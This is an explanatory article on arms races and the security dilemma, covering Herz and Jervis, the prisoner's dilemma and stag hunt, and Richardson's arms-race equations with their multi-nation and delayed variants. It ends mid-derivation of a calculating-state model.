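# Arms races and the security dilemma: Richardson's model, its game-theoretic successors and the evidence

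## The security dilemma and what it means for an arms race to be stable

In an arms race, rivals compete to acquire military capability, each responding at least partly to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons after 1945. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for the process in the first half of the twentieth century, and economists and political scientists have since modelled it using game theory. Most of this work rests on the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances as examples of such steps. The result of these responses is growing hostility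 that leaves neither side better off.

Rivals in this position may settle at a level of armament that neither will change on its own, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Depending on what keeps them there, they may escape only if the rewards and penalties of arming change, or it may be enough for each government to change its expectations of what the other will do.

### From Herz to Jervis

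The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz, who used it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority over them, a condition scholars of international politics call anarchy. Each group has to worry about attack or domination, so it gathers power for protection. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins, even if no group wants to conquer another.

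The British historian Herbert Butterfield published a similar idea in 1951. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the conflict in Herz's version to a world in which groups must "kill or perish", and the conflict in Butterfield's to a failure of imagination, in which leaders who know they have peaceful intentions cannot see how anybody could fear them. Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that adversaries could come to see each other's apparent hostility as a defensive reaction. Booth and Wheeler use "security dilemma" only for the predicament of leaders who must interpret another state's arms and decide how to respond, and call the spiral that may follow a "security paradox". Most writers use "security dilemma" for both.

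*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, gave the idea the form that later work has mostly followed. Jervis observed that people can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street without alarming their neighbours, but governments have few ways to make themselves safer without alarming other states. Britain, for example, depended on imports and wanted a navy that could keep the sea lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended.

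Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, or how far military technology and geography favour the attacker over the defender. Oceans, mountains and fortifications help the defender. Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours used also helped the defender, because it complicated supply for any invading army, including Russia's own. Jervis split the balance into two questions. The first, which bears on arms levels, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive spending to offset a dollar the opponent spends on attacking forces. The second, which bears on the danger of war in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces already in hand.

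The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a security seeker, a state that arms only for safety, can protect itself without frightening anyone. It can also recognise other security seekers by what they buy, and it gets some warning when a greedy state, one that would gain from conquest even if it were safe, starts to buy offensive arms. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was less pessimistic. A fixed fort cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, and most governments at those talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker. But Jervis also conceded that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft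 missiles, which look purely defensive. Booth and Wheeler make the same point about American missile defences, which Russian and Chinese planners see as protection for the United States while it attacks. Both sides have a case, because one is judging single weapons and the other whole forces. A state armed only with forts would threaten nobody, but few such states have existed.

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

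| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: safety seems to require attack, and arms races are likely | The dilemma remains, but rivals may be able to feel safe at the same time; closest to most periods of history |
| **Defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; purchases of offensive arms give warning | Doubly stable: security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms |

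Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, because generals and ministers expected a short war in which the first attacker would have a great advantage. Governments planned and armed on that belief, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis even wrote that the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood the available technology. That fits poorly with his remark, eight pages earlier, that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the years between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. His claim that the defence had the advantage is better supported.

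### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two small games make the argument about incentives and beliefs more exact. Suppose that states A and B each choose between restraint and arming, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4, the best, to 1, the worst, with A's number first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to arm whatever the other does:

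| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B does not arm, A gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by not arming. Arming is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both arm and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither armed.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual arming. A state that disarmed alone would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either state could rise from 3 to 4 by arming.

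The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit the others get nothing. Each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and arming if the other arms:

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

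Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, because arming alone would lower a state's payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, because disarming alone would lower it from 2 to 1. Both governments prefer 4, 4, but they can still end up at 2, 2 if each expects the other to arm.

It can be hard to tell which game a government thinks it is playing. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, compared the results of building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Nicholson concluded in favour of the railway. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that Nicholson left out the possibility that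 neither side would build. The two games differ in whether a government prefers that outcome to building alone. If Britain preferred no railways to being the only one to build, it was in a stag hunt, and a believable assurance from Russia might have been enough to stop it building.

An assurance that B will hold back is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because A gets its best outcome by arming while B holds back. The payoffs have to change before A will hold back too, and repetition can change them. If the two sides expect to face the same choice indefinitely, arming today puts future restraint at risk. Jervis analyses the repeated game much as he does the stag hunt.

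In a stag hunt, how confident a state must be of the other's restraint before it restrains itself depends on how good or bad each outcome is, not just on how the outcomes rank. Suppose the numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is, and A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only unarmed state is much worse, at −5 instead of 1, restraint is worth 9*p* − 5, and A needs *p* to be above seven-eighths. The game is still a stag hunt, but a fairly small doubt is now enough to make A arm. Jervis thought that this fear of exploitation drove the dilemma more than anything else. He used it to explain why Britain, protected by the sea, took a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent after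 the Napoleonic Wars, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, wanted to police them.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, find the stag hunt more apt than the prisoner's dilemma for many conflicts. The prisoner's dilemma is better known, but they suspect that theorists like it partly because its single equilibrium is convenient to analyse.

### What "stable" can mean

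Mutual arming is an equilibrium in both games, since neither side will disarm on its own. It is a strategic trap because both sides would prefer mutual restraint. If one side prefers mutual arming, perhaps because it hopes to use its weapons, they are in a conflict of interest rather than a trap.

People often call such a situation stable, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature. In the games above, a pair of choices is stable if neither side would change its own choice alone. Arms levels are stable if they return to where they were after a disturbance. For example, two states might be at rest, with each wanting half a missile more for every extra missile the other holds. Such a rule, which gives the level of arms one side settles on for each level the other holds, is called a reaction function. If A buys 100 missiles too many, B adds 50. A then wants only 25 more than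 its old level, so B cuts back to 12 or 13 above its own, and the disturbance dies away. If each side instead wants 1.2 missiles for every extra one the other holds, the 100 lead to 120, then 144, then about 173, and the buildup continues without end.

This second case is a runaway race, in which arms move away from any equilibrium until a budget, a war or a change of policy stops their growth. Richardson's equations give the exact condition that separates it from the first case. Both examples began at a Nash equilibrium, since each state held just the arms it wanted given the other's, so a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that arms levels are stable. Two states in a trap may each spend the same amount every year for decades, and an observer might not think of it as a race. Rising budgets are not enough to identify a runaway race, because arms also rise on the way into a trap.

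Crisis stability, by contrast, is the absence of an incentive to strike first. Without it, a government that wants peace may still attack if it thinks it will otherwise be attacked, which the economist Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that early arms-control theorists studying this problem concentrated on the advantage of a first strike over a second and the perceived likelihood of war. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lists Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt among the wars that began with a pre-emptive strike.

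When arms levels are equal and constant, a crisis can be either safe or very dangerous. If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 50 missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each silo, destroy about 75 missiles and keep 80. With submarines, arms levels can rise while a crisis stays safe. Jervis argued in 1978 that because one side's submarine missiles are not the main threat to the other's, either side could build as many as it liked without giving anyone a reason to strike first or even to build more in response.

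Better knowledge does not always help. The bombers and missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable on the ground, and Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### Do arms provoke or deter?

A much older view is that arms keep the peace, because an aggressor who expects heavy losses will not attack. In 1976 Jervis compared this view, the deterrence model, with its rival, the spiral model. In both models, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, governments cause war through policies that they wrongly expect to make the other side comply. In the spiral model, a government threatens a state that seeks security, and that state sees the threat as aggression and arms itself. In the deterrence model, a government appeases a greedy state, which sees the concessions as weakness and demands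 more.

The two models call for opposite policies, and each has a standard historical example. As Jervis summarizes them, threats led to insecurity and war in 1914, and British conciliation of Germany led to war twenty-five years later. Neither case is as clear-cut as this summary suggests. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) admits that even with the archives open, nobody can yet be sure whether the view of German intentions that guided British policy before 1914 was right. A foreign ministry is unlikely to judge an adversary's intentions any better in the middle of a crisis.

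Jervis used an exchange from 1949 to show how the security dilemma can draw intelligent people into a spiral without their seeing it. At the Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, the Western alliance, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, a Soviet objection proves Soviet guilt. Jervis was just as clear about the opposite error, which British leaders made in the 1930s. They were so alert to the danger of provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as another nervous defender of the status quo.

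Writers also disagree about what drives a spiral. Other lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treat tragic conflicts, which come from competition for security, as a separate category. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, so states seeking only safety could spiral without making any mistake. Better information ought to end a spiral driven by misperception, but it may not end the kind Glaser describes unless the means of defence or the costs of arming also change.

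The political scientist Randall Schweller raised a more basic objection in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, states would have little to fear and there would be no security dilemma. On this view, the possibility of greedy states creates the dilemma, so theorists who assume that all states seek security have assumed away its cause. The objection is sound, though limited, and Jervis gave it some support when he wrote that arms control had made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system liberalised, which suggests that the adversary's character had mattered all along.

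But the possibility of a greedy opponent is hard to rule out, because leaders cannot bind their successors and even a peaceful neighbour may turn greedy later. Booth and Wheeler quote the strategist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) identifies conditions under which an arbitrarily small chance of facing a greedy opponent makes both sides arm. Schweller's objection then reduces to the factual question of how often the state on the other side really is greedy.

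Several kinds of evidence bear on questions like that one, and none is enough alone. Richardson's equations and the later games show what follows from their assumptions. Experimenters can set the payoffs and watch what changes people's choices, though their subjects are not responsible for a country. Statistics on military spending can show whether rivals' budgets move together, but not what each government would have preferred. Records of wars can help show whether arms races tend to come before them, but the same quarrel may have caused both the race and the war. Historians can get closest to what leaders believed, though only for a small number of races, and arms-control treaties add some cases in which rivals tried to get out of a race. The competition in artificial intelligence is still under way and includes private companies, so it is uncertain how much of a theory about states and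 weapons applies to it.

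## Richardson's equations and their equilibrium

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British meteorologist, Quaker and pacifist who worked out how to forecast the weather by numerical calculation. He began to write the causes of war as equations while driving ambulances for a French infantry division during the First World War. He resigned from the Meteorological Office in 1920, when the Air Ministry took it over, because armed forces could use weather forecasts to plan their operations (Watson 2026, *Lewis Fry Richardson*). He retired early in 1940 to study war, and turned down a chair in meteorology because it would have distracted him. His theory of arms races reached a wide audience only with *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960, seven years after his death.

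Richardson's approach owed something to meteorology. Weather seems random to people who do not know how masses of air move, but it follows laws. Rapoport, in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, suggests that Richardson saw war the same way, as the product of forces over which individuals have little control. Richardson therefore set diplomacy and strategy aside and wrote equations for how two nations' arms change over time.

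### The two equations

Let *x* be the arms level of nation A and *y* that of nation B. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's arms are changing. If it is positive A is building, if it is negative A is cutting, and if it is zero A's arms stay where they are. Three things add up to this rate:

- **Reaction to the rival (ky).** Richardson called *k* and *l* "defence coefficients". They measure how strongly each side builds in response to the other's arms.
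- **Fatigue (−ax).** The more arms A already has, the more they cost, and the more this burden slows further building. The fatigue coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strong the effect is.
- **Grievance (g).** This is the push to arm that would remain if B had no weapons. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained that *g* and *h* represent feelings about "the treaty-situation" instead of about arms. They can be negative, in which case they stand for goodwill.

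The main example uses *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 3. Suppose A has 1 unit of arms and B has 2. A's arms are then growing at a rate of 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, while B's rate of change is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. B's arms stay constant only for a moment, because A's growing stock pushes B's rate above zero.

The equations are deliberately general. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that *x* and *y* could be military spending, warships, warheads or missile accuracy, and that A and B could be countries or alliances. He counts this as both a strength and a weakness, because people can apply the equations almost anywhere but cannot test them without first deciding what the symbols represent.

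Richardson read the fatigue coefficient *a* as the burden of arms, but Smith points out that it could also be the speed at which a country adjusts towards a level it wants. On Richardson's reading, if *a* and *b* double from 2 to 4 in the main example, each side ends up with 1 unit of arms instead of 3. On the other reading, governments are only moving faster towards the same targets, so *k*, *l*, *g* and *h* double as well and each side still ends up with 3. A statistician who estimated *a* from spending figures could not tell from that estimate alone which reading was right.

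### Reaction lines and the rest point

A's arms stop changing when ky − ax + g = 0, or:

x = (k/a)y + g/a

This is A's reaction function, also called a reaction line because it is straight. In the main example it is *x* = ½*y* + 1.5, so A would hold 1.5 units if B had none, and wants half a unit more for every unit B holds. B's line is y = (l/b)x + h/b, which is *y* = ½*x* + 1.5 here.

On a graph with A's arms on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, each point is a pair of arms levels. B's line starts 1.5 up the vertical axis and rises by half a unit for each unit to the right. A's line starts 1.5 along the horizontal axis and rises by two units for each unit to the right. The lines cross where both sides hold 3. To the left of A's line, A has fewer arms than it wants and builds, so the point moves right. To the right of the line, A cuts and the point moves left. Likewise, the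 point moves up when it is below B's line and down when it is above it. Wherever the two sides start, they end up at the crossing.

Putting one line into the other gives the rest point, where neither side's arms change:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

In the main example, both equilibrium levels are (6 + 3)/(4 − 1) = 3. Each side would hold 1.5 units even if its rival had no arms, and it holds the other 1.5 in response to the rival's arms. A rest point at which both sides hold arms is an armed equilibrium, since neither has reason to build more or less.

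The lines cross at positive levels only if A's line is steeper than B's. A's slope is *a*/*k* and B's is *l*/*b*, so the condition is *a*/*k* > *l*/*b*, or:

ab > kl

The equilibrium is stable only if fatigue outweighs reaction. Otherwise, if both grievances are positive, the lines diverge as they rise. The point representing the two sides' arms levels eventually enters the region between them, where both sides want more arms than they have, and arms grow without limit.

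The condition involves products because a disturbance passes from one side to the other and back. If B gains one unit, A wants *k*/*a* more, and B then wants *l*/*b* more for each of those. A full round multiplies the disturbance by (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*), which is ¼ in the main example, so it dies away. One government that reacts strongly is not enough by itself to start a runaway race. If A wants 1.5 units for each of B's but B wants only 0.5 for each of A's, a round multiplies the disturbance by 0.75 and arms still settle.

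The algebra confirms this. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* measure each side's arms from the rest point, with X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀. The grievances then drop out:

dX/dt = kY − aX

dY/dt = lX − bY

Deviations change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is either solution of:

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both solutions are real numbers when *k* and *l* are positive. Their sum is −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, both solutions are negative and every deviation shrinks. If *ab* is less than *kl*, one solution is positive and almost any deviation grows. Since neither the sum nor the product contains *g* or *h*, grievances affect where the rest point is but not whether it is stable.

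In the main example the solutions are −1, which governs the two sides' total, and −3, which governs the difference between them. If one side suddenly buys extra arms, only about 5% of the imbalance remains after one time unit, compared with 37% of the excess in the total. The two sides therefore become nearly equal well before their arms fall back to equilibrium.

When the sides are identical, the rest point is *g*/(*a* − *k*) for each, and it is easy to see what happens when the coefficients change:

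| Change to the main example | Rest point for each side | What happens to arms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Settle at 3 from any starting point |
| Grievances fall from 3 to 1 | 1 | Settle at a third of the old level |
| Defence coefficients rise from 1 to 1.9 | 30 | Settle at ten times the old level, slowly |
| Defence coefficients rise from 1 to 2.1 | −30, so out of reach | Grow without limit |

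As reaction gets closer to fatigue, small changes in how governments respond to each other make large differences to their arms, and an approach to equilibrium becomes hard to tell from a runaway race. Suppose both sides hold 3 when their defence coefficients jump. If the coefficients jump to 1.9, the race approaches an equilibrium, and each side holds about 5.6 after one time unit. If they jump to 2.1, the race runs away, but each side still holds only about 6.5 after one time unit. After ten time units the figures are about 20 and 60, but by then the race is far advanced.

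### Why disarmament without satisfaction does not last

Suppose that A and B agree to scrap all their weapons, and that nothing else changes. With *x* and *y* both at zero, reaction and fatigue vanish and only the grievances are left. Each side starts to rebuild at a rate of 3. Beckmann, Gattke and Reimer (2015), in *The Boulding-Richardson Model Revisited*, solve the equations for identical rivals who start from nothing, and in the main example their solution is:

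x = y = 3(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

Each side holds 1.90 after one time unit and 2.59 after two, and both are soon back at 3. The lecture notes quote Richardson as saying that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent". Peace lasts only when arms and grievances are all zero, which he called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction".

If B alone scraps its 3 units, it starts to rebuild at a rate of 6, because it faces a fully armed rival and has a grievance. A responds at first by cutting its arms to about 2.4, but by then B has rebuilt to more than 1.8, and A begins to rearm. After two time units both hold 2.8. An observer who watched only the first half-unit of time might conclude that unilateral disarmament had worked.

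Cutting grievances has a lasting effect. If *g* and *h* fall from 3 to 1 and nobody scraps any weapons, arms still decline from 3 towards 1, reaching about 1.3 after two time units. Lower defence coefficients or higher fatigue coefficients would also lower the rest point. A treaty that only removes weapons changes none of these numbers, so in a stable race it just delays the return to the old rest point. The delay could still be useful if diplomats use it to settle the quarrel.

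### The threshold between disarmament and runaway

By contrast, a single cut in arms can be enough in one kind of unstable race. Suppose reaction is stronger than fatigue, with *k* = *l* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 1, and both nations feel goodwill instead of grievance, with *g* = *h* = −3. The rest point is again 3 for each side, but it is now unstable because *kl* = 4 is greater than *ab* = 1.

Adding the two equations gives the rate of change of the total, *s* = *x* + *y*:

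ds/dt = s − 6

If the total is above 6, it grows, and it grows faster the further above 6 it is. If it is below 6, it shrinks until there are no arms left. Two nations with 3.1 units each will have 6 each after 3.4 time units and will go on building, while two with 2.9 each will have none by then. How the total is divided does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. If A has 5 and B has 2, A cuts at a rate of 4 while B builds at a rate of 5, so the total rises from 7. The two sides soon become equal, and then both build.

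On the graph, the line that divides the two outcomes runs from 6 on one axis to 6 on the other, through the rest point. Together with the earlier cases, this gives four possibilities when both grievances have the same sign:

| | Fatigue outweighs reaction (*ab* > *kl*) | Reaction outweighs fatigue (*ab* < *kl*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grievances on both sides** | Armed equilibrium, wherever arms start | Runaway race, wherever arms start |
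| **Goodwill on both sides** | Disarmament, wherever arms start | Disarmament or a runaway race, depending on where arms start |

The bottom right case is the only one in which the starting point matters. It resembles the stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, although here the outcome depends on the quantity of arms, not on what each side expects of the other. A single agreement that cut both sides from 3.1 to 2.9 would end the race for good, and a panic that raised both from 2.9 to 3.1 would start one.

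Richardson found it troubling that nations with no aggressive intent could end up in a runaway race. He thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness", meaning that observers see large arsenals and infer a large *g* when the cause is a large *k*. This is close to the error Jervis described in the spiral model. In Richardson's version, the error is easy to make because a rival's arms growth looks the same from outside whichever the cause.

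Richardson also answered the objection that nobody can have less than zero arms. He let *x* stand for a nation's defence budget minus its exports to the other side, so that a negative value meant that trade outweighed the threat. On this reading, the fall in *x* continues past disarmament towards what Rapoport describes as ever-increasing cooperation. Richardson fitted the equations to the budgets of the European powers for 1909–13 and concluded that a little more trade or slightly lower spending might have tipped them towards peace.

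### Reacting to something other than the rival's level

In the original equations a government reacts to how many arms its rival has, whatever it has itself. It might care about the gap instead. Richardson tried this too, and replaced the reaction term with *K*(*y* − *x*) for A and *L*(*x* − *y*) for B:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − by + h

He thought of the first version as driven by fear and this one as driven by rivalry. Multiplying out shows that A's own arms now hold it back twice, once through fatigue and once because they close the gap. Its total fatigue is *a* + *K*, and the condition for stability becomes:

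(a + K)(b + L) > KL

This always holds when the coefficients are positive, so a runaway race is impossible. If *K* and *L* are 1 in the main example, both sides settle at 1.5, the level each would hold without a rival. They would settle there even if *K* and *L* were 100, because neither side has a gap to close once they are equal.

Richardson rejected this as an adequate description because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that rivalry played some part. His reason is less decisive than it looks, because the gap version is always stable only if both sides would be satisfied with parity, and governments often want more. Smith mentions the British policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. If each side wants twice what the other has, the reaction term is *K*(2*y* − *x*). With *K* = 3 and *a* = 2, each side's reaction coefficient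 is 6 and its total fatigue is 5. Because reaction exceeds fatigue, the equilibrium is unstable and a runaway arms race is possible.

A government might also react to how fast its rival is arming rather than to the size of its rival's arsenal. Beckmann, Gattke and Reimer explored this version, in which A's rate of change depends on B's. The resting level is then always the level that each side would choose alone, 1.5 in the main example. It is stable if the two sides' responses to a one-unit rise by the other, multiplied together, come to less than 1, so a restrained government can make up for an aggressive one. In this version, a large arsenal that has stopped growing provokes no reaction, and a cut by one side leads the other to cut too.

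They also let each side move up or down by a fixed step, and the chance of moving up rises with the other side's hostility. The reaction then has a maximum, while fatigue keeps growing with a side's own level, so escalation always stops at some level. The runaway race in Richardson's version depends on his assumption that a government's reaction grows in proportion to the threat, however large the threat becomes.

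The three economists then compared the equations with daily records of hostile and cooperative acts between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1995 to 2003, a period that includes their war of 1998–2000. Each country's accumulated hostility helped to predict the other's next moves, as Richardson's reaction term implies, but not its own, although his fatigue term implies that it should. This counts against using the equations for hostility in general. It is weaker evidence about arms races, because major offensives dominated the wartime data and a government at war has reasons to ignore costs that would restrain it in peacetime.

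### Three or more nations

Adding a third nation can turn two quiet rivalries into a runaway race. Suppose that each nation's fatigue coefficient is 1, its defence coefficient towards each of the others is 0.6, and its grievance is 1. Any two of them on their own are stable, because 1 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.6, and would settle at 2.5 units each. With all three, each nation faces two rivals. If all hold the same amount *x*, each one's arms change at the rate:

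dx/dt = 0.6x + 0.6x − x + 1 = 0.2x + 1

This is always positive. If the three nations start from nothing, each has about 32 units after ten time units. The growth never stops, because each has one source of fatigue and two sources of fear.

*When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) quotes Richardson's statement of the general result, that three unstable pairs of nations always make an unstable triplet and three stable pairs may also make an unstable triplet. For identical nations to be stable, fatigue must be more than twice the defence coefficient when there are three of them, and more than three times when there are four. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) wrongly states that three identical nations, like two, are stable whenever fatigue is greater than the defence coefficient. Its example of a stable case has a defence coefficient of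 0.05 and fatigue of 0.1, which is exactly on the border of stability, where any grievance makes arms grow without end.

An alliance can stabilize such a race. Richardson assumed that when two nations become allies, the defence coefficients between them fall to zero. If B and C in the example stop arming against each other, but A still reacts to both and both still react to A, a disturbance that passes from A to its rivals and back is multiplied by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The race therefore settles, with A at about 7.9 units and each ally at about 5.7. In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, Šiljak (1976) proved that, for any number of nations, an alliance of this kind cannot make a stable race unstable and tends to lower the level at which arms settle.

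But the proof assumes that the alliance does not make outsiders more afraid of the allies, an objection Šiljak himself raised. In the example, if A's defence coefficient towards each ally rises from 0.6 to more than about 0.83, the race runs away again. *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) assumes a similar fear. When three nations are all hostile to one another, each fears that the other two will combine against it, and the model gives an explosive race. Whether alliances calm arms races therefore depends on how much they frighten the countries left out, which cannot be derived from the equations.

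A third party might also try to calm the other two. Beckmann and colleagues give the example of NATO on a peacekeeping mission, which becomes more involved as the rivals arm and makes them arm less. They set fatigue at 0.05 and the strength of every reaction at 0.1, so the rivals' arms would grow without limit if nobody intervened. With the peacekeeper, arms rise and fall in an endless cycle. Rising arms draw the peacekeeper in, its involvement brings arms down, it withdraws, and arms rise again. This cycle depends on the chosen numbers. With slightly more fatigue the swings would die out, and with slightly less they would grow.

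### Delayed reactions

Governments do not react immediately. They need time to find out what a rival has built, to get money from a legislature and to build factories. In 1978 Walter W. Hill published a version of the equations with a delay, τ, in which each side responds to the arms that both of them had τ time units ago:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

The rest point is the same as before, but a long enough delay makes it unstable even if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, proved that arms settle only if the delay is shorter than:

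τ₋ = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

In the main example *a* + *b* is 4 and *ab* − *kl* is 3. The square root is therefore 2, and the critical delay is 2π/12 = π/6, or about 0.52. If the unit of time is a year, that is a little over six months. Hill's own condition put the limit three times as high, at π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of one time unit, the system would be stable by Hill's condition, but it is well into the unstable range.

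Beyond the critical delay, arms levels swing around the rest point and the swings get larger. A government that has fallen behind keeps building after it has caught up, because it is still responding to old figures. Its rival then falls behind and does the same. In the main example, the difference between the two sides becomes unstable first, so they keep overtaking each other. Faria and Martynyuk show that longer delays never restore stability. They also show that when hostility is not constant and its effect is not linear, a race that passes the critical delay may settle into a steady cycle or break down suddenly.

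They conclude that there is a reaction time beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. This is too strong, because Hill's equations make the doubtful assumption that a government is as slow to notice the burden of its own arms as it is to notice its rival's arms. If each government felt its own burden immediately and only its reaction to the rival were late, no delay could make the rest point unstable as long as *ab* was greater than *kl*. A finance ministry usually knows what its own country spent last year much better than an intelligence agency knows what the rival spent. The true case is probably somewhere in between, since existing programmes are hard to cancel, so the danger from delay is real but smaller than the formula suggests.

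### What the equations leave out

Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He did not think they described how governments ought to behave, or how a careful government would. In 1951 he called this treatment of nations a caricature, though he thought it instructive because large groups behave more regularly than individuals do. Rapoport adds that Richardson did not deny that strategy and prudence matter. He wanted a simple model first, and expected others to build better ones on it.

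The most obvious omission from Richardson's models is choice. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that the states react automatically and never decide anything, either about arms or about whether to attack. The states also do not look ahead. In the main example, a government that agrees to disarm begins to rebuild immediately, without having foreseen this or asked whether the agreement was worthwhile. Since the equations include no decision to attack, they also have no bearing on crisis stability. Richardson believed that a runaway race could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could also lead to bankruptcy, and the equations include neither outcome.

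Richardson's equations also have no budget limit. Fatigue slows building, but spending has no ceiling, so arms can grow forever in the model. Economists have usually dealt with this by adding national income to the equations. Richardson himself saw that arms are supposed to overawe a possible enemy, but in the original equations they only provoke. His 1951 article therefore included a measure of each side's "submissiveness" alongside its defence coefficient, which allows for the deterrence that the older view of armaments relied on.

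Richardson's equations also don't distinguish changes in incentives from changes in beliefs. If the defence coefficients fall from 1.9 to 1, arms fall from 30 to 3, whether leaders have come to trust each other or have built fortifications that make the other side's weapons less useful. To separate the two, one has to start from what each government wants and expects and derive its reaction function from that, as later theorists did.

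Richardson's equations can show that arms will persist, but they contain no payoffs, so they cannot show whether an armed equilibrium is a strategic trap that leaves governments worse off. Two governments might each hold 3 units of arms out of fear, and both wish that neither had any. Two others might each hold 3 units because they value military prestige or want an army to keep order at home, and be content. If the two pairs had the same coefficients, their arms would follow the same path.

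## Why calculating states still arm

Richardson's governments react without weighing anything up. To see whether calculation would get them out of an armed equilibrium, suppose that each has a loss to minimise. A wants to be 3 units ahead of B, as a margin of safety, and also dislikes paying for arms. If A holds *x* and B holds *y*, A's loss is:

(x − y − 3)²/2 + x²/2

The first term grows as A falls further short of its margin, and the second grows with A's own arms. B's loss is the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. Both governments want to be ahead, so at least one of them must fall short of its margin.

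For any given *y*, A does best to build until a little more would add as much to its burden as it takes off its shortfall. This happens when x = y + 3 − x, so A's best reply is:

x = (y + 3)/2

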